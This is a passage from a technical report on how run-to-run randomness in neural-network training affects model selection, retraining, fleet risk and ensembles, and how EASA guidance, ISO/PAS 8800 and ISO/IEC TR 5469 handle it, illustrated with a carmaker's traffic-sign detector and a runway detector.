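Some of the winner's lead may be real. If true performance varies between runs with standard deviation τ, and test luck adds variation with standard deviation σ, the real share of the lead is about τ²/(τ² + σ²) when both are normally distributed. For Jordan's small image classifiers, with a true spread of 0.033 points and a measured spread of 0.149, that share is 5%. For his fine-tuned BERT models, with spreads of 2.08 and 2.24 points, it is 86%. Choosing the best run is therefore worthwhile for the BERT models but gains almost nothing for the image classifiers. The carmaker gains mainly by rejecting its one bad run, not by ranking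 the other nineteen.

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) reports a search for lucky seeds. Picard trained a small classifier on a standard set of small photographs with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. He also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst runs differed by about half a point. Picard notes that researchers often treat gaps of these sizes as publishable improvements.

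Picard's results don't support his conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. At 90% accuracy on 10,000 images, Jordan's formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points between the scores of equally good models, almost exactly what Picard measured. The best of 10,000 such models would score about 0.9 points above the mean, and Picard's best scored 0.8 above. The model trained with his best seed would probably score close to 90% on new images.

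Picard's warning about unintended searches applies either way. Every change to a model, even a useless one, produces a new random outcome, so a researcher who keeps whatever raises the score is also selecting lucky runs. A carmaker that has tried eighty variants on the same frames before its final twenty runs has to count all hundred as candidates.

### Testing the winner on fresh data

The simplest remedy is to choose the model on one set of frames and test only the winner on another. If the carmaker uses 1,000 frames to choose and 3,000 to test, the standard deviation of the final score rises only from 0.27 to 0.31 points. The carmaker has to keep all frames of the same sign in one set, because otherwise nearly identical frames would end up in both.

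Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used this kind of split to measure optimism in public rankings of language models. They picked the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half, repeating this 200 times for each benchmark. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and by 0.73 after their proposed statistical correction. The full rankings use more tasks, so their errors are smaller. On one test of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high.

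A team without fresh data can use a stricter bound. If the carmaker computes a lower bound on accuracy for each of the twenty models at 99.75% confidence, the chance that any of the twenty bounds is wrong is at most 5%, so the winner's bound is valid whichever model wins. For a score of 97.0% on 4,000 independent frames, that bound is 96.2%, compared with 96.5% at 95% confidence. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) proposes a more elaborate method that uses every candidate's predictions on the test set. Unlike testing the winner on fresh data, both methods require a complete list of candidates.

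### Is the seed a setting like any other?

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that developers should tune the seed as they tune the learning rate, because it affects performance. He considers three uses of seeds safe: choosing a model, building an ensemble (several models that vote), and measuring how sensitive training is to the seed. He calls two uses risky. One is to fix a single seed, which doesn't guarantee repeatable results and may understate what a design can do. The other is to compare two designs by varying only the seed, as Reimers and Gurevych did, which samples a narrow range of the models each design can produce. Of 85 language-processing papers he checked, 48 contained a risky use.

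Unlike a good learning rate, which usually still works after the data or software changes, a good seed loses its advantage. Summers and Dinneen got nearly the full spread of outcomes by changing one bit of one weight, so even a small change to the procedure is effectively a new random draw.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) also supports this. It measures models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across 2,047 tabular datasets, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the average raised AUC by 0.045. On datasets cut to 10,000 rows, the gain was only 0.005, while choosing the best of several settings still raised AUC by 0.039. Roth attributes the gain from settings to real differences between them. The results for 5,000 rows and above come from a separate group of large datasets, so they are only roughly comparable with the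 results for small ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between seeds and settings at 10,000 rows.

For a model claim, how the team chose the seed hardly matters, because a fresh test measures the chosen weights directly. For a process claim, "train twenty and ship the best" is a separate procedure, and counting its failures directly would take twenty training runs per trial, or 1,180 for 59 trials. This procedure would rarely ship a model that fails the ordinary test. But D'Amour and colleagues found almost no correlation between a run's ordinary score and its accuracy on corrupted images, so the run with the best ordinary score could be as likely as any other to do badly in heavy rain. A team that needs the model to work in rain has to include rain in the tests it uses to choose a run.

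### Retraining as a new draw

A carmaker that retrains its detector every month ships a new random draw from the models its training process could produce, so test results for January's model may not hold for February's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to support a reliability claim about a new learned component with data from earlier versions, because nobody can explain the models well enough. A claim about all future updates therefore has to be a claim about the process that produces them.

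A team can't carry over its confidence in an old system to a new one, even if the new one is certain to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, showed that using the old system's reliability as the prior for the better system can give predictions that are too optimistic after testing. Suppose the old detector was equally likely to miss 10% of signs in snow or none, and the new one is equally likely to miss 1% or none. Fifty clean tests of the new detector practically rule out a 10% miss rate, so the old prior gives an expected miss rate of 0.05%. But the tests don't rule out a 1% miss rate, so the correct expected rate is 0.38%, about seven times higher.

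The carmaker could test every new model or rely on a bound on the training procedure's failure rate. A bound alone is weak over many updates. With 59 clean runs, the carmaker can only show that at most about 5% of runs are bad. At a 5% rate, sixty monthly updates would include three bad models on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. Showing that this chance is at most 5% would take about 3,500 training runs without a failure. New footage also changes the procedure each month, so the old runs don't strictly cover it.

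Testing every model is enough if the team can repeat all the tests that its safety case relies on, uses data that had no part in training or selection, and holds back any model that fails. How often training produces a bad model still matters a little. If a bad model passes the tests one time in twenty and a good model always passes, about 0.3% of released models are bad when 5% of training runs produce bad models, and about 5% are bad when half of the runs do.

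Tests of a retrained model can build on the tests of the model it replaces. When two models give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so the error rate can't rise by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to check updates by labelling only a sample of the disagreements. Where the old and new models disagreed too often for approval without labels, harmless updates needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when inputs were labelled at random. Most of the updates retrained only a final layer, and a new seed there changed almost no answers. Fully retrained networks disagree far more, on about 8% of photographs in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments, so the saving would be smaller. The check also only compares the new model with the old one, so it can't reveal mistakes that both make. If it tolerates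 a loss of one percentage point of accuracy per update, ten updates could lose ten points.

Relying on the bound makes sense where nobody can test each model and an occasional bad one is tolerable, for example in a service that retrains a text classifier for thousands of customers. A bound also helps with decisions made before the model exists. Choi and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for retraining a medical device in advance, with acceptance criteria that each new version must meet. The failure rate shows how often the plan will produce a version the maker has to reject.

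An update can also disrupt other parts of the system. The software that tracks signs from frame to frame may depend on the old detector's usual confidence, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a new model can invalidate safety margins set for its predecessor. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) suggests computing a region of weights where a safety property provably holds, and moving any update that falls outside the region back into it. This makes an updated model less like a fresh draw from the training process. If the property concerns typical inputs, however, the proof relies on a finite sample of them and can fail.

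### One draw in a million cars

A million cars with the same weights all depend on one training run, so run-to-run variation doesn't average out over the fleet. Suppose one run in twenty produces a bad detector, and testing doesn't reveal which ones. Suppose also that a fleet of a million cars would have 10 serious accidents a year with a good detector and 1,000 with a bad one.

| Fleet of a million cars | Average accidents a year | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 500 |
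|---|---|---|---|
| One model in every car | about 60 | 216 | 5% |
| Twenty models, 50,000 cars each | about 60 | 49 | less than one in a million |
| A separate model in each car | about 60 | 8 | practically zero |

Every row has the same expected harm, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 accidents, and the same risk to each driver as assessed before training. A regulator may still object to a one-in-twenty chance of a thousand accidents, and could reasonably prefer a mixed fleet.

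But mixing models makes faults harder to find. If every car had the same bad model, it would cause ten accidents in about four days, and the maker could recall the cars. If one of twenty models were bad, it would take about ten weeks to cause ten accidents among its 50,000 cars. If each car had its own model, nobody would see a pattern. The maker would also have to test twenty models instead of one, and a fault from the training data would be in all of them.

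Releasing one model in stages limits the damage without those drawbacks. In a first group of 10,000 cars, a bad model would cause about ten accidents a year and a good one about one every ten years. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version by Bishop and colleagues, in which each stage depends on a conservative bound computed from the safe driving so far.

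### Voting between runs

An ensemble puts several models into each car. If three runs vote and each independently has a 5% chance of being bad, at least two are bad only 0.7% of the time. Voting reduces the chance of a bad fleet, whereas giving different cars different models only spreads the harm.

Voting is less effective against ordinary errors, because runs tend to fail on the same inputs. If a share θ of runs fails on an input, a majority vote of three runs fails on it with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. The table shows three cases in which a single model misses 1% of signs overall.

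| Share of runs that miss a hard sign | Share of signs that are hard | Majority of three misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.52% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.00% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 1.12% | 0.64% |

A majority vote makes the result worse when most runs are wrong. A car that stops when any one of three models reports a sign misses fewer signs, but it also stops for every false alarm from any of them. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes a compromise that weights each model's vote by its confidence and reliability.

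The evidence favours combining models that differ in more than the seed. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that the more two models' training methods differed, the less similar their errors were, and that pairs differing only in initialization made the most similar errors. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) notes that two identical networks protect only against random hardware errors. Requiring two different networks to agree adds a third outcome, "undecided", and the car needs a safe response to it.

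In ordinary software, voting among different versions of a program has improved reliability on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three from Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, voting by majority, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent, but voting still improved reliability.

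Three networks need roughly three times the computing power in every car, and a team still has to test the whole combination before it can claim a miss rate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe how aircraft makers weighed such drawbacks. Airbus used separately written programs in its A320, A330 and A340 families, though certification did not rely on them. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

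## How EASA treats training randomness and generalisation

Companies need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to put a learned component into an aircraft in the European Union. EASA's established methods assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, which nobody can do with a network's weights. EASA therefore developed learning assurance, a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model, and published it in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper lists numbered objectives, most with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the evidence EASA expects to accept. It covers only systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and whose weights stay frozen in service.

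Suppose a company builds a camera system that finds the runway for pilots during landing, and its twenty training runs give the same scores as the carmaker's, including the one failure. The company wants to know which EASA objectives these runs help it meet.

### A process built around one trained model

Much of learning assurance comes from joint work between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. Their 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, used a landing guidance system as its example and introduced a W-shaped development process. Conventional development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds steps for preparing data, training a model and verifying it before engineers build it into the aircraft's software.

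In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report on a second joint project, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe how a team selects its final model. The team trains candidates and compares them on validation data (equivalent to a development set) until it has a single trained model, which it then evaluates on a separate test set. They warn that evaluating several models on the test set without careful control can invalidate the guarantees about performance on new data.

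If the runway company first chooses its detector on validation data, it can then run the detectors from the other nineteen seeds on the test frames without harm, as long as the results don't change its choice. If it tests all twenty and ships the best one, it needs new test frames or a stricter bound.

### Bounds on the generalisation gap

In objective LM-04, EASA asks the applicant to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. If G is that gap, a bound has the form

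P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the chance that the statement fails. The probability is over possible training sets of a fixed size. Twenty seeds on one training set are therefore no check on δ, because they all share one draw of the data.

A classic bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, which measures how flexible a family of models is. With N training examples, the version that EASA quotes is

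G < √((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N).

For common neural networks, d is roughly the number of weights or more. With a million weights, ten million training images and δ = 5%, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 27 billion images. A tiny network with d = 1,000 would have a bound of about 3 points with the same ten million images. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large networks are often too large unless the amount of training data is unreasonable.

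The VC bound is loose because it covers every model in the family at once. That coverage helps a company that trains many runs, because the bound holds for whichever one it ships, including the best of twenty. But a small generalisation gap doesn't mean a small error. A collapsed detector that is right half the time on both training frames and new ones has no gap.

In the meantime, EASA also allows a company to compute a bound from a large test set. For one frozen model and n independent test frames, a simple bound on how far the true error can exceed the measured error, with confidence 1 − δ, is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 4,000 frames and δ = 5%, that is 1.9 points, however many weights the network has. If the company tests all twenty models and ships the best, it has to divide δ by twenty, and the bound grows to 2.7 points. The exact binomial method gives a tighter bound for a model that is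 nearly always right. Both methods test the deployed model directly, so other training runs add nothing to the result.

In objective LM-14, EASA asks the applicant to verify the bounds from LM-04 using the test set. This makes sense for bounds derived from theory and the training data, but an applicant that computed its bounds from the test set would need a second test set to verify them. Neither objective covers this case.

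### Several meanings of variance and stability

Four other objectives concern variance, reproducibility or stability, and the meanings of these words shift between them.

In LM-07-SL (SL stands for supervised learning, or training on labelled examples), EASA asks the applicant to account for the "bias-variance trade-off" when choosing a family of models and to provide "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process".

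Bias and variance here describe how a family of models behaves when a team trains it on different datasets. If f(x) is a model's prediction for input x, y is the true value and f̄(x) is the average prediction over all the models that training could produce, the expected squared error is

E[(f(x) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var(f(x)).

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a runway 1,000 metres away, and the estimates from retrained versions average 1,020 metres with a standard deviation of 30. The squared bias is 400, the variance is 900, and the typical error is √1,300, or about 36 metres.

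By the law of total variance, the variance of 900 has a part that comes from the training data and a part that comes from the seed. If twenty seeds on one dataset give a standard deviation of 18 metres, the seed accounts for about 324 and the data for the other 576. A seed study alone would miss nearly two thirds of the variance. EASA suggests estimating variance by cross-validation or by resampling the data, as in the bootstrap. These methods capture both parts because, as Summers and Dinneen showed, even a one-bit change makes a long training run produce a different model. However, each model trained this way uses fewer distinct examples than the final one.

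EASA recommends avoiding overly complex model families because their high variance would harm reproducibility. Coakley and Gundersen's experiments support this advice for forecasting models but not for image classifiers.

EASA doesn't define reproducibility in this objective. It could mean that the company can repeat a run and get the same weights, which requires fixed seeds and deterministic software, or that new runs give models of similar quality. The link to low variance suggests the second meaning, which is the only one that gives a reason to train with several seeds. The runway company could reproduce its shipped run exactly even if one in twenty new runs fails.

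In LM-08, EASA asks whether the bias and variance of the selected model meet the levels the applicant set beforehand. The means of compliance define bias as the mean of the in-sample error and variance as its statistical variance. EASA's formula for the generalisation gap treats the in-sample error as the model's error on the training set. A single model has only one such error, so its variance has to be taken over something else, and EASA doesn't specify what.

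The variance could be taken across training examples. For a detector that is either right or wrong on each frame, it is then p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. Every model with a 3% error rate has a variance of 0.029, so the variance adds no information beyond the mean. It would be informative for the distance estimator, because two models with the same average error can differ in how often they are badly wrong. The variance could also be taken across repeated trainings, which the twenty runs measure directly. On either reading, a large network can memorise its training set, which makes the in-sample error nearly zero.

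LM-11 comes closest to requesting a multi-seed study. In it, EASA asks for "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". Its glossary defines a learning algorithm as stable if small changes in the training data produce only small changes in the model. The means of compliance, which refer to section 6.4.1 of the 2020 report with Daedalean, mention replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors. Applicants may also consider other factors, such as random initialisation, the optimisation method and hyperparameter tuning. EASA expects managing these effects to help show that the learning process is repeatable.

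In LM-12, stability is a property of the trained model. The applicant has to check that small changes in the input, such as sensor noise, cause only small changes in the output, throughout the conditions the component is designed for. Formally, ‖x′ − x‖ < δ should imply ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, where δ and ε now stand for small distances. The check applies to one frozen set of weights, so a company that retrains its detector has to repeat it. Results from other training runs can't replace the check, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly equal scores on ordinary test data can respond very differently to corrupted images.

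| Objective | What varies | Do twenty seeds on fixed data answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 and LM-14, generalisation gap | The training set | No |
| LM-07-SL, variance of a model family | The training set | Only the seed's part |
| LM-07-SL, reproducibility of training | The run | Yes, if it means similar results |
| LM-08, variance of in-sample error | Unclear: training examples or runs | Only if it means runs |
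| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | The training data, and optionally initialisation and other choices | The optional part |
| LM-12, stability of the trained model | The input | No |

### Why a stability analysis needs repeated seeds

Random initialisation is optional in LM-11, but an applicant can hardly do the rest of the analysis without repeated runs. Suppose the runway company wants to know how much labelling errors matter. It trains one model on clean labels, which scores 96.9%, and one on data with 1% of the labels wrong, which scores 96.4%. If scores normally vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The power formula for comparing two procedures shows that the company would need at least six runs of each kind to detect a real half-point effect reliably.

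The collapsed run makes the comparison even harder. If the one run with wrong labels had scored 91.0%, the company might have blamed the labels for a failure that also happens with clean data.

None of these objectives specifies a number of runs, a pass mark or a method for computing an interval. In LM-02, EASA asks applicants to define their own metrics and acceptable levels for variance and stability, and to record them in their planning documents along with the initialisation strategy. Those documents are a suitable place for a performance threshold, a tolerance and a number of runs, because applicants have to write them before they see any results.

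Leaving the numbers open is reasonable, because the right tolerance depends on what the component does and whether the team tests each model before release. But a company could then offer three runs as its stability analysis, and three runs without a failure can't show that failures are rare. An assessor who thought the study was too small would have no published minimum to cite. The unclear meaning of variance in LM-08 is harder to defend, because two applicants could report different quantities under the same name.

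### How the objectives scale with risk

Aviation engineers assign each item of software or hardware a development assurance level. Level A is for items whose errors could contribute to a catastrophe, and level D is for items whose errors have minor effects. Ground systems, such as those for air traffic control, use similar scales. EASA specifies which objectives apply at each level. LM-04, LM-07-SL, LM-08, LM-11 and LM-14 appear to apply at levels A to C and to be at the applicant's discretion at level D. LM-12 appears to apply at every level.

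For now, EASA accepts no learned components that contain items at level A or B, because it has little experience with them and lacks means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. On the ground scales, it accepts only the levels at which the five objectives seem to be discretionary. The objectives that could require repeated training would therefore be mandatory only for airborne components at level C. If the runway detector is at level D, the company could skip the stability analysis and rely on direct tests of the shipped model.

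Engineers can sometimes assign conventional items a lower assurance level if independent items back each other up. EASA doesn't currently allow this for items within a learned component, so a company can't lower its requirements by having models from two training runs vote. The restriction is sensible because models trained with the same procedure often make the same mistakes.

### What the MLEAP project tested

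EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find methods that would meet the hardest objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the final report from May 2024 (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), describes experiments on three aviation tasks. One was transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% wrong words. Another was finding damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was training networks to reproduce the lookup tables of a collision avoidance system for drones.

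The team first compared several generalisation bounds on small models and datasets, and then applied them to the aviation tasks. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also behaved differently depending on the network's architecture, so results from one type didn't carry over easily to another. Some measures based on the size of the weights were negatively correlated with generalisation, so models that scored better on them tended to do worse on new data.

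This is a practical problem for LM-04 because an image detector is usually a deep network. A theoretical bound will probably be too loose, so the company will have to rely on a large test set. Belkacem and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction.

They compared three groups of methods for assessing stability. Statistical methods measure performance on samples of data, formal methods prove properties of a network mathematically, and empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement.

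| Kind of method | Is the training algorithm stable? | Is the trained model stable? | How large is the variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Works | Works | Works |
| Formal | Doesn't work | Works | Works poorly |
| Empirical | Doesn't work | Gives limited confidence | Works poorly |

Formal methods fail for the training algorithm, probably because it is too large to analyse. Engineers can prove something about how one small network responds to noise, but not about all the networks that training might produce, so they have to sample those networks. The ratings are advance judgements of what each kind of method can do, so they are weaker evidence than the results on bounds.

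Belkacem and colleagues describe statistical evaluation as choosing test data and metrics and applying them to the system, with artificial perturbations to extend the data. This evaluates one trained model. Evaluating the training algorithm requires a sample of models from repeated training runs, but they don't specify a number of runs in their summary. They warn that the usual technical metrics capture reproducibility poorly.

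They also found that regulators and standards bodies use different terms. EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the AI standards of ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, tend to use "robustness" for both. Stability as a property of a training algorithm is largely absent from ISO and IEC's technical literature on information technology.

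### Rules still in preparation

The Concept Paper is guidance, but EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products with unusual features.

In November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, which contains requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) describes the notice as a generic framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still moving toward such domain-specific requirements.

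The objectives may change before they become law. EASA's slides on the proposal from November 2025 show that it keeps some of the Concept Paper's ethics objectives unchanged and moves others elsewhere. An applicant who plans a stability study around the present wording of LM-11 should expect to revise the study.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the framework to advanced automation and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning. Scores from reinforcement learning runs can differ by a large fraction of their average, so how many runs a stability analysis needs will matter more there than for image detectors.

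In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants. The questions cover the choice of data, performance, generalisation, robustness and monitoring in service. None covers how much the model would change if the applicant trained it again, although a regulator could raise this under verification.

More detailed methods may come from industry. The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly developing a standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Target publication dates given in 2025 ranged from June to December 2026. EASA plans to use this work to help complete its means of compliance. Where no agreed method exists, the runway company has to propose its own number of runs, performance threshold and interval, and persuade EASA that they suit the project.

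## How ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 treat training randomness and statistical evidence

ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in December 2024, contains requirements for AI in road vehicles that a project can claim to meet. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a technical report that offers guidance to engineers in any industry but sets no requirements. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as the emergency stop on a factory robot. The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, report that the committee wrote TR 5469 in liaison with the team that maintains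 IEC 61508.

Both full texts are for sale, and ISO offers only the contents list, foreword and introduction of PAS 8800 for free. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 without changes, and its 2024 edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, is free.

### Errors and arguments in PAS 8800

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), separates two sources of risk. One is malfunction, such as a software fault or a broken chip, which carmakers already manage under ISO 26262. The other is functional insufficiency, a weakness in a component that works as its engineers built it. For example, a detector with no software or hardware fault may still miss signs in fog. The missed sign is an AI error, and the fog is the triggering condition that exposes the weakness. PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 to cover such cases.

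The carmaker's failed run, which scored 91.0%, would be a functional insufficiency if the team shipped it. The detector isn't good enough, even though the code has no errors and no hardware has failed.

The ISO/PAS 8800 committee concedes that AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It concentrates on the assurance argument, the part of a safety case that covers the AI system. Each project writes its own argument and chooses its evidence, so a carmaker can decide whether to include a study of repeated training runs.

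ISO's August 2024 draft also lists "assurance claim points" among its annex headings. At such a point, the team justifies one assumption, inference or piece of evidence in its argument. If the carmaker used the other nineteen runs as evidence about the shipped detector, it could use a claim point to explain why that detector is an ordinary draw from the training procedure.

Other headings in the draft and the final contents list include hyperparameter tuning, uncertainty quantification, retraining, and principles for training and evaluating models. No heading mentions seeds or repeated runs, but the text under any of these could cover both.

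Hawkins reproduces many of the requirements in PAS 8800. The team must show that the AI system meets its safety requirements and provide evidence for confidence that the system has no unintended functions. The team must test AI components on their own where possible, then test the integrated system. Every component test case needs a pass/fail criterion. If the system meets a requirement in only part of its intended conditions, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. These requirements concern the system the team has built, so they call for evidence for claims about the model.

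### From missed signs per thousand miles to one chosen model

In work for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins, a safety lecturer at the University of York, applied PAS 8800 to a road-sign detector. He starts with a safety analysis of the vehicle, which sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet over the same distance gives the acceptable chance of missing one sign. The car sees each sign in many video frames, so the system architect decides how many frames must contain a detection. These steps lead to the 95% requirement that the carmaker uses.

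He gives no figures for the first steps, so suppose the car is allowed to miss one sign in 500 and films each sign in 40 frames. If the detector had an independent 5% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the car would almost never miss a sign in all 40. A detector that missed one sign in twenty in every frame, and found the others in every frame, would also find the sign in 95% of frames, but it would miss 25 times as many signs as allowed. Two training runs with the same score per frame could differ in this way, so the carmaker should also score each of its twenty runs by the share of whole signs it misses.

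Hawkins has two further requirements, on false detections and on locating the sign to within 1.2 metres. He combines all three into one metric, mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more signs, raises fewer false alarms and draws more accurate boxes. The detector must score at least 0.90, and the team has to justify that this threshold satisfies the three requirements. The binomial interval for a detection rate doesn't apply to mAP, because mAP is not a share of successes, so a team would need another method, such as resampling the test signs with the bootstrap.

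The detector must also reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some may not occur in practice. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of about 30 images per combination for all the signs together. The team found too few images with heavy rain, so it added synthetic ones.

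The team starts training from the weights of a network that an autonomous truck had used. It trains many candidate models, keeps those that meet the requirements on internal test data, and picks one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. The team then tests the chosen model, Model 3b, on a separate verification dataset created by people who took no part in development. In a further analysis with artificial haze, Model 3b's score stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

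Hawkins mentions no seeds, repeated runs or confidence intervals. The final score comes from separate verification data, so choosing the best of many candidates does not inflate it. But the haze limit has no margin for test-sampling error, so at the haze level where the measured score just reaches the required 0.90, the true score is about as likely to be below 0.90 as above it. The limit also applies only to Model 3b, and a retrained model could fail at a lower haze level.

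The candidates' scores would show some variation if the team kept them. Hawkins recommends a development log that records the team's decisions and reasons, and the team could list every candidate there. He doesn't explain how the candidates differ. If their settings differ, the share that failed does not estimate the run failure probability for any one training procedure. If only their seeds differ, the carmaker already has the multi-seed study and only has to report it. Even then, the study would cover only adaptation from the truck's network, because every candidate starts from the same weights.

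### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

In TR 5469, the committee sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. The examples for a car are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A sign detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A network that reports camera faults |
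| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the car needs emergency braking |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

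The committee also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards. No sufficient set of methods was known for Class III when the report came out. A neural network may contain software libraries in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III. The stop-sign detector is at level A1, so the carmaker needs convincing additional methods to argue that its model belongs in Class II.

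To find these methods, the team divides the system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data, including training, and producing outputs. For each stage, it chooses desirable properties, methods to address them, and criteria for accepting the results. A carmaker could choose consistent training as a property of the second stage, with an upper bound on the run failure probability as its criterion. In Egawa and Mariani's example, the criteria instead measure a single trained network's performance on pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets.

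The Bureau of Indian Standards edition contains the committee's full list of properties and risk factors:

- the level of automation and the control that people keep
- transparency and explainability
- complex environments, vague specifications, and conditions that change after training
- resistance to deliberately misleading inputs
- hardware faults
- the maturity of the technology

The list does not include run-to-run variation. The committee observes that the outputs of AI systems seem probabilistic although the models are often deterministic, but it attributes this to the complexity of the environment rather than to chance in training.

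### Random errors in training

In its discussion of testing, the committee recognises that chance affects training. It writes that even with a well-designed dataset, training may not produce the intended behaviour, and that "both systematic errors and random errors can occur during training". Such errors can violate safety goals. The committee advises teams to detect them in testing and reduce them during training, but does not say how many runs to do or how to estimate how often a run goes wrong.

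The distinction between random and systematic failures comes from IEC 61508. Random failures occur in hardware at unpredictable times, and engineers assign them a rate. Systematic failures have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design or manufacturing process. A bad training run has features of both. It happens by chance, but once the team freezes the weights, every copy of the detector misses the same frame every time. Engineers can't treat a bad run as a random hardware failure, because hardware failure rates are based on the assumption that different copies fail at different times.

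Safety engineers discussed this problem while TR 5469 was still a draft. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin (2022) described two findings to a system safety mailing list. A group in Cambridge had reordered the same training data to produce networks that behaved differently, and researchers at Google had shown that deep networks are often highly underspecified. Ladkin had already argued that the committee was approaching the subject wrongly.

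Process failure mode and effects analysis, which the committee recommends for offline training, is the most natural place in TR 5469 for a count of failed runs. For each step of a process, engineers ask what could go wrong, what would follow and how they would notice. They commonly also rate how often each failure occurs. The committee mentions bias and limitations in training as problems to look for. The carmaker could add "the final run produces a detector that is weak in rain" and support its rating with the twenty runs, one of which failed, giving an upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate. Engineers would look for this failure by testing the finished detector in rain. The committee doesn't ask for such a figure, so a team could also rate the failure as "rare" based on opinion.

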